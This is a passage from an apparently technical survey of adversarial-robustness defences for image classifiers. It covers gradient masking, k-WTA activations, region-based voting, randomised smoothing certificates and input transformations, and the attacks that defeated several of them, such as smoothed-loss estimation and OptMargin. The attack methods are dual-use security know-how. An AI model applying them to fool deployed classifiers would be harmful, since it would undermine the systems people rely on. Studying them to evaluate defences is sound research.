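In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated. Brendel and Bethge scaled down the readout layer, which produces the logits, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with distilled networks. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. The softmax may have saturated because the penalty, max(0, z), is zero when z is negative, and so doesn't limit how far training can lower the logits of the wrong classes.

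They acknowledged that they had retrained the networks without the original code and could not rule out differences. Their saturated ReLU network had 98.1% clean accuracy, compared with 95.24% for the original, and they did not report an attack on a convolutional network. They therefore concluded only that Nayebi and Ganguli had not yet shown that the robustness was more than a numerical effect.

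The evidence for a numerical effect is still strong. The retrained networks had similarly heavy-tailed weights, but attacks on them succeeded once the attacker had a usable gradient. Gradients of exactly zero cannot explain all the earlier failed attacks, because Nayebi and Ganguli reported that the image kept changing during the long Adam attack. But a gradient made up mostly of rounding errors could keep changing the image without bringing it closer to being misclassified.

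Saturation can also inflate robustness estimates made without running an attack. The CLEVER score uses the size of a network's gradients at random points near a picture to estimate how large a change the network can withstand. Goodfellow noted in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that a network whose sigmoid gradients round to zero would get an extremely good score.

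### An activation function that jumps

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to mask the gradient on purpose. They took it that an accurate classifier will always have adversarial examples, and asked whether a network could make them "evasive rather than eliminated". Their only change was to replace each ReLU layer with the k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA):

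φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

Here y holds all the totals in a layer. The designer sets a sparsity ratio γ, and k is γ times the size of the layer, rounded down. For example, γ = 0.1 keeps the largest tenth of the totals.

A layer with totals of 3.0, 1.201, 1.200 and 0.4 and a k of 2 passes on 3.0, 1.201, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third total by 0.002, the layer passes on 3.0, 0, 1.202 and 0. The next layer suddenly loses the second unit's entire contribution and gains the third's. A ReLU cannot cause such a jump, because a unit's output has already shrunk to zero by the time it switches off. The jumps are larger with a smaller γ, because the units near the cutoff have higher totals.

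As long as the set of winners stays the same in every layer, the network is a linear function of the picture, so its output consists of many small linear pieces with jumps between them. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a layer with random weights, the pieces get smaller as the layer gets wider. They also plotted the loss of trained networks around test pictures and found a jagged surface, whereas a ReLU network's is smooth.

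Xiao and colleagues argued that a network with so many jumps can still be trained because a small change to the weights, unlike a small change to the picture, alters the winners for only a few training pictures at a time, and adding up the loss over many pictures hides the jumps. Training slowed down at low values of γ. With ordinary training, they started γ at 0.2 and reduced it by 0.005 every two passes through the data until it reached 0.1.

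They also expected BPDA to fail, because they knew of no smooth replacement for the activation and thought that any approximation would accumulate errors from layer to layer.

They evaluated the defence on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and an L-infinity budget of 0.031. The robust accuracy is the lowest against any of their attacks:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy |
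|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, a k-WTA network with ordinary training kept 62.2% accuracy under attack, while the ReLU network's accuracy fell to zero.

The attacks behind these figures were short. Projected gradient descent ran for 40 steps on CIFAR-10. The Carlini and Wagner attack ran for at most 20 iterations in each of five search rounds, far fewer than its inventors had used. It also minimised L2 distance, although the budget was in L-infinity.

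### Recovering the slope by averaging

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen recently published defences, including k-WTA, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose k-WTA because it masks gradients deliberately, and its success would have contradicted earlier work that treated gradient masking as a fundamental flaw.

They objected to the assumption that gradient attacks are always stronger than attacks that only query the model. Xiao and colleagues had tested transfer attacks, but not attacks that query the defended network directly, and Tramèr and colleagues consider transfer a weak test because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside. (Mahmood and colleagues later put the defence through black-box tests of their own.)

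They first extended projected gradient descent from 40 steps to 400. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin between the correct class's logit and the next highest along a random direction. Within a 0.1% change to the input, the margin alternated between roughly constant stretches and jumps to new levels. The gradient gives the slope of one plateau but no information about the next jump.

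Suppose each plateau is 0.001 wide, and that in some direction the loss falls by 0.01 along each plateau and then jumps up by 0.03. The gradient is −10 on every plateau, so an attacker who follows it to raise the loss will move in the opposite direction. Yet a move of 0.03 in the original direction, about the usual budget, crosses thirty plateaus and raises the loss by 0.6, an overall slope of +20.

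An attacker can recover this overall slope by smoothing the loss, that is, by averaging it over random points x + δ around the picture. If δ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the gradient of the smoothed loss is the average of

[L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] · δ / (2s²)

over many draws of δ. When the loss is higher at x + δ than at x − δ, the pair adds a push towards δ. The individual jumps average out and the trend remains.

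Tramèr and colleagues took 100 steps and used 20,000 nearby points for each, with a standard deviation of 8/255, for a total of two million evaluations per picture. The formula printed in their paper averages the gradients at the nearby points, but elsewhere they describe the method as a black-box attack, and they had proposed estimating the gradient from differences in the loss. In the example above, averaging the gradients would still give −10, because only differences in the loss include the jumps.

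The attack reduced the accuracy of the k-WTA network with ordinary training from a claimed 13.1% to 0%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 50.0%, as quoted by Tramèr and colleagues, to 0.16%. A ReLU network with the same training had 43.6% in the original tests, so the new activation appears to have removed the benefit of adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in several defences. If the attack used in training does not reliably find adversarial examples, the network does not learn to resist a stronger attack. Xiao and colleagues had trained with eight steps of projected gradient descent, which the jumps make unreliable.

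AutoAttack exposed much of k-WTA's weakness without being adapted to it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran it on an adversarially trained k-WTA network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% and measured 18.50%. The most effective of AutoAttack's four parts was Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and was limited to 5,000 queries. It reduced accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for the best gradient attack. Another gradient attack, FAB, did not fool the network on any image. A black-box attack that beats every white-box attack is a warning sign of gradient masking. An accuracy of 18.50% could still be mistaken for partial robustness, and bringing a k-WTA network close to zero took an attack designed for the defence.

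Athalye and colleagues use the term "shattered gradients" both for gradients spoiled by numerical instability and for gradients that do not lead towards a higher loss. These two problems need different remedies. A saturated network has a useful gradient that is too small for the computer to represent, and an attacker can recover it with one backward pass at a lower gain. In a k-WTA network, the computer can calculate the gradient accurately at almost every point, but the gradient does not lead towards a higher loss. Changing the scale or the precision would not help, so the attacker has to sample the loss over a region about as wide as the perturbation budget. Checking for zeros in the gradient would detect the problem in the saturated network but not in the k-WTA network.

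### Later bounded and switching activations

Some later designs were tested against stronger attacks. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks* (2021) divides units into small groups and selects the winner in each group at random. The paper claims "profound adversarial robustness" in its full title and tests the claim with AutoAttack and EOT. However, EOT averages over the network's random choices for a single picture, not over nearby pictures as the attack that broke k-WTA did.

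Recent work on bounded activations mostly uses them to support adversarial training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, proposed the function

f(x) = x + (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(−αx))

after first clipping x to a range around zero. Without the clipping this is algebraically the same as softplus, a long-established smooth version of ReLU. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this activation reached 51.96% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 49.82% for ReLU. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is the best of many values of α with one run each, and the second is the best of three runs.

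The best value of α was 36, which makes the function clip any total beyond about ±1.85. A clipped unit has a gradient of exactly zero, as in a saturated network. Yu and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack, such as one that ignores the clipping on the backward pass. AutoAttack's gradient-free component offers some protection against overestimating robustness, but the k-WTA case shows that it may not be enough.

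*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial training works best when the activation's largest second derivative, a measure of how sharply it bends, is between 4 and 10. For the function above, this value is α/4, or 9 at the best setting. The gain that Yu and colleagues measured may therefore come mostly from the smooth bend rather than the clipping.

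The closest recent relative of the saturation penalty is a defence for spiking networks, whose units send a pulse when an internal voltage passes a threshold and otherwise stay silent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, penalise voltages that come too close to the threshold:

penalty = average of max(0, δ − |V − V_th|)

Here V is the voltage, V_th the threshold and δ the width of the margin around it. Like Nayebi and Ganguli, they gradually raise the penalty's weight from zero. They also add noise to the units, which makes firing probabilistic.

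Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty makes the gradient sparser and so limits the damage an attack can do. But a unit that either fires or stays silent has a true gradient of zero almost everywhere. Training relies on a surrogate gradient, a smooth substitute that is largest near the threshold, and an attacker can choose a different one. They also argue that random noise is less likely to flip a unit far from its threshold. This argument does not depend on the gradient, but adversarial changes are not random. The attacks they describe, the fast gradient sign method and three forms of projected gradient descent, all need a useful gradient.

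Two other papers have addressed this weakness in testing. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking a network through the surrogate used to train it can make the network look more robust than it is, and uses several surrogates instead. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the surrogate to each unit's voltage where the usual one has become "invisible". This is close to what Brendel and Bethge did by lowering the gain, and it would be a natural adaptive test for a network trained to keep its voltages away from the threshold.

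## Region-based classification: a majority vote over nearby points

Region-based classification labels a picture by classifying many slightly altered copies of it and taking the most common label. Unlike distillation and the activation defences, it leaves the network unchanged. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) proposed it as a practical defence, with no proof that it worked. The following year, an attack designed for it brought its accuracy close to zero. A very similar vote, with a different kind of noise, then became the most widely used probabilistic way of proving that a classifier is robust.

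### Why a vote might help

Cao and Gong started from a measurement. They took one MNIST picture of a 0 and used the three Carlini and Wagner attacks to turn it into each of the other nine digits. Around the original and each adversarial example they drew 10,000 random points from a hypercube:

B(x, r) = all pictures y with |yⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ r for every pixel j, and every yⱼ between 0 and 1

With r = 0.3, the network labelled almost all the points around the original as 0. For most of the adversarial examples, it also labelled a majority of the surrounding points as 0, even though it gave the example itself a different label.

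This happens because the attack, with its confidence parameter at zero, stops at the boundary between two classes. If that boundary were flat, about half of the surrounding points would lie on each side, and neither class would win a clear majority. A clear majority for 0 means that the region with the wrong label must be narrow at that point, like a spike reaching into the correct class. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, later confirmed this by measuring the distance to the nearest boundary in many random directions. From a minimal adversarial example, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class.

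For each picture, Cao and Gong draw 1,000 points at random from the hypercube around it, run the ordinary network on all of them and return the label with the most votes. The defence needs no retraining, so it works with a network that is already in use, but each prediction takes 1,000 times as much computation.

The half-width r has to be large enough to reach outside the spike, but not so large that the vote changes the labels of ordinary pictures. Cao and Gong chose r using 5,000 clean pictures held out of training. They started at r = 0 and raised it in steps of 0.01 for as long as the vote was at least as accurate as the bare network. The largest value that passed was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 (about 5 of the 255 brightness levels) on CIFAR-10. The rule uses no adversarial examples, so the defence is not tied to a known attack. Choosing r this way also more or less guarantees that the defence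 loses no clean accuracy. On the test pictures the vote matched the bare network exactly, at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, while a distilled CIFAR-10 network reached 88.3%.

### The geometry of random displacements

The defence's random displacements are more than twice as large as the attack's average change, yet the network still recognises the digit. A number drawn uniformly between −r and r has a root-mean-square (RMS) size of r/√3, which is about 0.17 for r = 0.3. Over the 784 pixels of an MNIST picture, this gives an L2 length of about 4.8. The targeted L2 attack on the same network changed pictures by 2.01 on average, or 0.07 per pixel in RMS terms.

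What matters is the direction. A label changes only when the picture moves towards a boundary, and a random displacement contains very little movement of that kind. Its component along any one chosen direction is typically about 0.17, out of a total length of 4.8, whereas the attacker spends the whole 2.01 on a direction that works. (Most MNIST pixels are black and can only get brighter, so part of the displacement is a general lightening of the picture. The unchanged clean accuracy suggests that the network tolerates this.)

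Unlike a clean picture, an adversarial example at the tip of a spike can be moved out of its class's region in almost any direction, so the defender can choose the direction at random.

### Success against attacks aimed at the bare network

Cao and Gong took 100 test pictures from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the target label when the network classified only the picture itself and when the label came from a majority vote over nearby points.

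| Targeted attack | MNIST, single | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 100% | 19.1% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 29% |
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 38% | 11% | 72% | 50% |
| Saliency map | 100% | 53% | 100% | 78% |

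These are grey-box results, although Cao and Gong assumed an attacker who knows the network, r and the number of votes. Vote counting has no gradient, so they computed every adversarial example on the network alone and then tested it on the region-based classifier.

The one-step method is the weakest attack on the bare network, but it beats its own iterative version against the vote on both datasets. In a test of gradient masking that would be a warning sign, and here too it means that the stronger attacks were optimising for the wrong goal. They minimise the change to the picture, which leaves it just past the decision boundary, where the vote can correct it. The less precise attacks overshoot the boundary, so their adversarial examples survive the vote. Cao and Gong noticed this pattern and concluded that an attacker might need to reformulate the optimisation problem.

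Attackers who accepted any wrong label did much better, and in the designers' own tests the vote gave little protection against some of the oldest attacks. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted one-step attack beat the vote on 100% of pictures with an average L-infinity change of 0.0079, or two brightness levels. The untargeted saliency-map attack succeeded on 98% of MNIST pictures and 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

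### High confidence and amplified noise

Cao and Gong also raised the attack's confidence parameter, κ, to push the examples further past the boundary. On MNIST, the targeted attack reached 100% success against the vote when κ was about 20, with 70% more noise than at κ = 0. On CIFAR-10, reaching 100% success took twice the noise.

One value of κ for every picture is wasteful, since many pictures need less. In a combined test, Cao and Gong tried values of κ up to 40 and kept the smallest change that worked for each picture and target. Success was again 100%, and the average L2 changes were these:

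| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single classification | 2.01 | 0.18 |
| Distilled | 1.95 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary, with the vote | 2.65 | 0.26 |

The majority vote made a successful attack about 32% harder on MNIST and 44% harder on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it gave almost the same protection as defensive distillation, which other researchers had already dismissed.

Cao and Gong objected that some of the high-confidence MNIST examples no longer looked like the original digit, and that the attack's true success rate was therefore lower. The objection is fair for MNIST but does not apply to CIFAR-10, where an L2 change of 0.26 is far below the 1.74 that the usual L-infinity budget allows.

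They also designed an attack for their own defence. It takes an ordinary adversarial example x′ and moves it further along the same line:

x″ = x + (1 + α)(x′ − x)

Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are clipped to the nearest bound. Setting α = 1 doubles the noise. The best version of the attack succeeded 64% of the time on MNIST, at α = 1, and 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, at α = 1.8. Above those values of α, the success rate fell because the image passed through the target class's region into another class's region.

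Cao and Gong took these peaks as evidence that the defence resists adaptive attacks, but the test was weak. The line from x to x′ is the shortest way to the boundary, and there is no reason to expect it to lead to the middle of the target's region. The attack never computes the vote. An attacker who only wants a wrong label also succeeds if the point passes into a third class. Even at its peak, the CIFAR-10 attack had an L-infinity change of only about 0.02, or 5 brightness levels, which is within the usual budget of 8.

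### OptMargin: an attack on the whole neighbourhood

He and colleagues did what Cao and Gong had suggested and reformulated the problem. Their attack, OptMargin, looks for a small change after which the picture and its surroundings are all misclassified. It takes the Carlini and Wagner objective, with its single penalty for a label that is still correct, and replaces that penalty with a sum over 20 shifted copies of the picture:

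minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ₁(x′) + … + ℓ₂₀(x′))

ℓᵢ(x′) = max( Z(x′ + vᵢ)_y − maxⱼ≠y Z(x′ + vᵢ)ⱼ , 0 )

Here y is the correct class, Z gives the logits and vᵢ is a fixed shift. Each term is positive while the network labels the copy shifted by vᵢ correctly, and zero once some wrong class has a logit at least as high as that of y. Nineteen of the shifts are random orthogonal vectors of equal length. The last is zero, so that the unshifted picture also gets a wrong label.

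Twenty fixed points are enough to beat a vote of 100 random ones that the attacker cannot predict, because the attacker only needs most of the hypercube to be misclassified. He and colleagues placed their shifts further out than the defender usually samples. On CIFAR-10, each shift had an RMS size of 8 brightness levels per value, while a random point in the hypercube is typically about 2.9 away.

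As a rough estimate, suppose the boundary is flat. A random shift of RMS size 8 then typically moves the picture about 8 units towards or away from the boundary (measured as an L2 length in brightness levels). Among 19 such shifts, the one that goes furthest back towards the correct class typically goes about 15 units, so the attack must carry the picture about 15 units past the boundary to keep even that copy misclassified. A defender's point moves it back by only about 2.9 units, so practically every vote goes to a wrong label. The estimate agrees well with measurements on CIFAR-10, where OptMargin's changes were about 17 units longer than those of the minimal attack. Using 1,000 votes instead of 100 would only estimate the same lopsided majority more precisely.

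The tests by He and colleagues used 100 pictures from each dataset, with Cao and Gong's values of r and a vote over 100 nearby points. The sizes of the changes below are RMS values, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy with vote | MNIST change | CIFAR-10 accuracy with vote | CIFAR-10 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0 | 93% | 0 |
| Minimal L2 attack | 95% | 0.073 | 71% | 0.82 |
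| OptMargin | 1% | 0.158 | 5% | 1.13 |
| Fast gradient sign | 16% | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 |

OptMargin needed considerably smaller changes than the high-confidence attack with κ = 40, which needed changes of 0.214 and 2.86. The difference was especially large on CIFAR-10. The objection about legibility is also weaker for OptMargin, because He and colleagues report that the original digit remains distinct on MNIST, although the changes are visible. In a smaller test on ImageNet, OptMargin cut the vote's accuracy from 66% to 16% with an RMS change of about a quarter of one brightness level.

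OptMargin also defeated the vote on networks that had gone through adversarial training, leaving it only 10% accuracy on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack needed an RMS change of 4.08, compared with 1.13 on the ordinary network. Most of this increase came from adversarial training, which on its own had raised the change needed by the minimal attack more than fourfold, from 0.82 to 3.83. Adding the vote to the ordinary network raised the change an attacker needed by only a little more than a third, from 0.82 to 1.13.

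The attack is slow because every step runs 20 copies through the network. In the worst case, it took about 8 minutes per picture on one graphics card. He et al. point out that the defender, who runs 100 copies or more, slows down by a larger factor than the attacker.

### Telling the new examples from clean pictures

OptMargin examples fool the vote, but their surroundings are unusual. He and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest boundary, and noted the class on the other side, in 1,000 random directions around each CIFAR-10 picture and in 784 directions, both forwards and backwards, around each MNIST picture. The boundary tended to be farther from clean pictures than from OptMargin examples, though on MNIST no single threshold separated the two groups.

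A small neural network given all the distances and a summary of the neighbouring classes did separate OptMargin examples from clean pictures. On an ordinary MNIST network, it wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean pictures and missed 7.2% of OptMargin examples. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it wrongly flagged 3.6% and missed 1.2%, though that test used only 100 pictures.

The detector is not yet a defence. He and colleagues had trained it on OptMargin examples. When they trained it on minimal adversarial examples instead, it missed 74.1% of the OptMargin examples on MNIST, which suggests that a new attack might get past it just as easily. Nobody had tried to build adversarial examples whose surroundings imitate those of a clean picture, and He and colleagues left open whether an attacker could. The detector was also slow, taking up to 70 seconds per picture to collect the distances.

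### Randomised smoothing: a proof from a noisy vote

OptMargin moves the picture until most of its noisy copies have a wrong label. The distance required depends on how one-sided the original vote was. If 99% of the copies around a clean picture get the right label, an attacker should have to move the picture further than if only 60% do. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turned this idea into an exact theorem. It lists Cao and Gong's vote among earlier heuristic versions of the technique. Other researchers had already proved guarantees for the technique, but with smaller radii than the true ones.

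Randomised smoothing replaces the hypercube with Gaussian noise, in which each pixel value changes by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that the base classifier f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability that f(x + noise) = c

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every picture within an L2 distance R of x, where

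R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. A normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below its mean plus 1.28 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With the same σ, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R would be about 1.16.

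The proof asks what the worst possible base classifier would look like. Suppose there are two classes, and the only known fact is that 90% of the noisy copies of x get label A. An attacker wants to shift x by some vector δ so that fewer than half of the copies get A. The base classifier that would help most is one that puts all the points labelled B on the side the attacker is heading for, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To give B exactly 10% of the copies, that boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations from x, which is a distance of 0.64. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, the share of copies labelled A is

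Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ)

A shift of 0.5 leaves A with Φ(0.28), or 61% of the copies, and a shift of 0.64 leaves it with exactly half. No other base classifier with the same 90% vote can give A a smaller share after the same shift, so the smoothed label cannot change for shifts shorter than 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the best possible, because for any longer shift the smoothed label changes for some base classifier with the same vote.

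The argument uses no gradients and assumes nothing about the network, so a better attack cannot invalidate it. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least r, and it gives a lower limit, apart from a small statistical error.

That error arises because no one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

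1. Run 100 noisy copies through the network and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run another 100,000 copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 minus this limit for p_B.
4. If the lower limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit for p_A is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, this method cannot certify a radius of 1, however robust the classifier is.

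A larger σ raises the cap, but the noise hides more of the picture. Ordinary networks classify noisy pictures poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. With the best σ for each radius, their ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

### Limits of the certificate

The guarantee covers L2 changes, and the certified radii are small. A change of length 1 could move 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each. An ImageNet network typically takes 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 values. Shifting them all by 8 levels makes a change of length 12, far larger than any radius Cohen and colleagues report. A radius of 0.5 covers a uniform shift of only a third of a level.

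The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same within the certified radius. A misclassified picture can also have a large certified radius, so certified accuracy counts only correct labels.

An attacker can also bring the vote close to a tie, without changing any label, by making a well-chosen change to the input just inside the certified radius. A defender who draws a limited number of copies will then often abstain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

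Finally, certification is slow, taking 15 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies of each picture, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures.

### Adding a denoiser

Training a network on noisy pictures takes a lot of compute, and someone who only rents access to a classifier cannot retrain it. Smoothing an ordinary network without retraining hardly works. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found that a standard ImageNet network smoothed this way had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5. The paper instead puts a denoiser D, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of the unchanged classifier f, so that each vote is f(D(x + noise)).

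Earlier defences used denoisers to remove the adversarial change, and attackers broke them. Here the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender adds. An attacker can still try to exploit the denoiser's weaknesses, but the theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network. If the denoiser works badly, the votes are less one-sided and the radius shrinks, but the guarantee still holds within that smaller radius.

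Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers partly to restore the original picture and partly to make the classifier give the denoised picture the same label as the original. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. They still reached 31% without access to the classifier's weights, by training the denoiser on substitute models. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

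The large gain came with better denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise of many different strengths. In training, a diffusion model sees pictures of the form √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · noise, where the step t sets the strength. To match the noise used in smoothing, the defender picks the step at which

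σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ

and multiplies the noisy picture by √αₜ. The model then estimates the clean picture in a single pass, and a standard classifier labels the result. On ImageNet this gave a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, without any further training.

An image generator normally removes noise over hundreds of small steps, but Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found that this made the classifier less accurate than removing the noise in a single pass. The step-by-step procedure adds fresh noise at every step and fills in sharp details that were not in the original, sometimes from a different class. A single pass gives a blurrier but more faithful picture. When the noise is very strong, though, even a single pass adds content that was not in the original, and at radius 3 the method's certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained network.

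The denoiser accounts for only part of the improvement, because the classifiers were also trained on much larger image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the best version with this extra data reached 65.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. A smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on denoised images still reached 63.8%.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the denoiser misjudges the noise. The error remains in the picture, so the classifier receives something unlike its training data. They search for noise that makes the denoised picture as hard as possible to classify and train the classifier on the results, which is adversarial training applied to the defender's own noise. On ImageNet, they report 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at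 1.0, against 68% and 59% for ordinary training on denoised pictures. These figures come from 100 pictures, so gaps of 5 or 6 points are not very reliable. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, they report 62.8% and 46.6%.

Another weakness is that the same σ is used for every picture. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion-based classifier with σ = 0.25 certified 57% of pictures at radius 0.5 and none at 1.0, while σ = 1.0 gave 32% and 19% at the same radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, therefore choose σ separately for each picture. An attacker might then change the picture so that the defender picks a different σ. To prevent this, they choose σ with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The whole system is certified up to the smaller of the two radii. They checked their proofs by computer in the proof language Lean.

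On ImageNet, their system certified 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. In the same tests, a standard diffusion-based classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 reached 64.4% and 52.4% at the two smaller radii, but certified nothing at 2.0. The flexible choice of σ therefore certifies a few points less at small radii but gives some protection at large ones, and it takes about 60% more time.

In the ImageNet comparison below, the first four methods could use a different σ for each radius, and the number of test images varies.

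| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy pictures (2019) | 49% | 37% |
| Standard network with a custom denoiser (2020) | 33% | 14% |
| Standard network with a diffusion model (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% |
| The same, with adversarially chosen noise in training (2025) | 74% | 64% |
| Diffusion model with σ chosen for each picture (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% |

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a way to calculate how noise spreads through a locally linearised copy of the network. It reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

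Other researchers avoid voting by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. If a two-class score f(x) can change by at most K (its Lipschitz constant) per unit of L2 distance, its sign cannot flip within a distance of |f(x)|/K. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, a classifier with a known constant needs only one forward pass to certify a picture, and the result is certain rather than very probable. It is hard, however, to build an accurate network whose constant is both known and small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such a network to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1.0. That is well below what smoothing achieves, although their ImageNet network trained without the additional data used for the best smoothing results. At the much smaller radius of 36/255, or 0.14, it certified 41.2% on ImageNet, and a smaller version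 reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10 using generated training pictures.

All these certificates fall far short of the budgets that attackers usually get. An L2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every L-infinity change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues' system certifies 8.8% of pictures at a radius of 1.75. The best adversarially trained network keeps 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack at the L-infinity budget of 8/255, but without a proof. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because an L2 ball of that size also contains many changes that the L-infinity budget forbids.

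## Compressing, quantising and rebuilding the image before classification

Region-based classification and randomised smoothing classify many noisy copies of a picture and take a vote. Other defences try to clean the picture before classifying it, by compressing it, rounding its pixel values or rebuilding it from other material. If g is the transformation and f is the classifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)) for a picture x.

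*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five such transformations on ImageNet and reported that the best stopped most attacks. The following year, Athalye and colleagues used two general techniques, BPDA and EOT, to reduce accuracy under the strongest transformation to zero. Attackers still use both techniques in 2026.

### The idea behind JPEG as a defence

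In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) started from the fact that nearly all the pictures used to train classifiers are JPEG files. JPEG files make up only a small part of all possible pictures, and a network doesn't learn how to classify pictures outside that part. An adversarial change probably moves a picture out of it, so compressing the picture again might move it back.

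One experiment tested JPEG compression against the fast gradient sign method on an ImageNet network. On clean pictures, the network gave its preferred label an average probability of about 0.6. An attack with a budget of 1/255 cut that label's probability to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. With budgets of 5/255 and 10/255, compression made almost no difference.

As a control, Dziugaite and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixel changes that JPEG had made to each picture and added them to the adversarial example. This noise was the same size as JPEG's changes but did not help, so the structure of the compression matters. They still called JPEG "far from a solution", because even the largest perturbations they tested were barely visible.

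### Five transformations

Guo and colleagues included JPEG among their transformations, along with two other simple ones and two that rebuild the picture.

The cropping and rescaling defence takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 picture, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. An attack fits its perturbation to the exact position and scale of the picture. Each crop shifts the perturbation and magnifies it about two and a half times, which may make it less effective.

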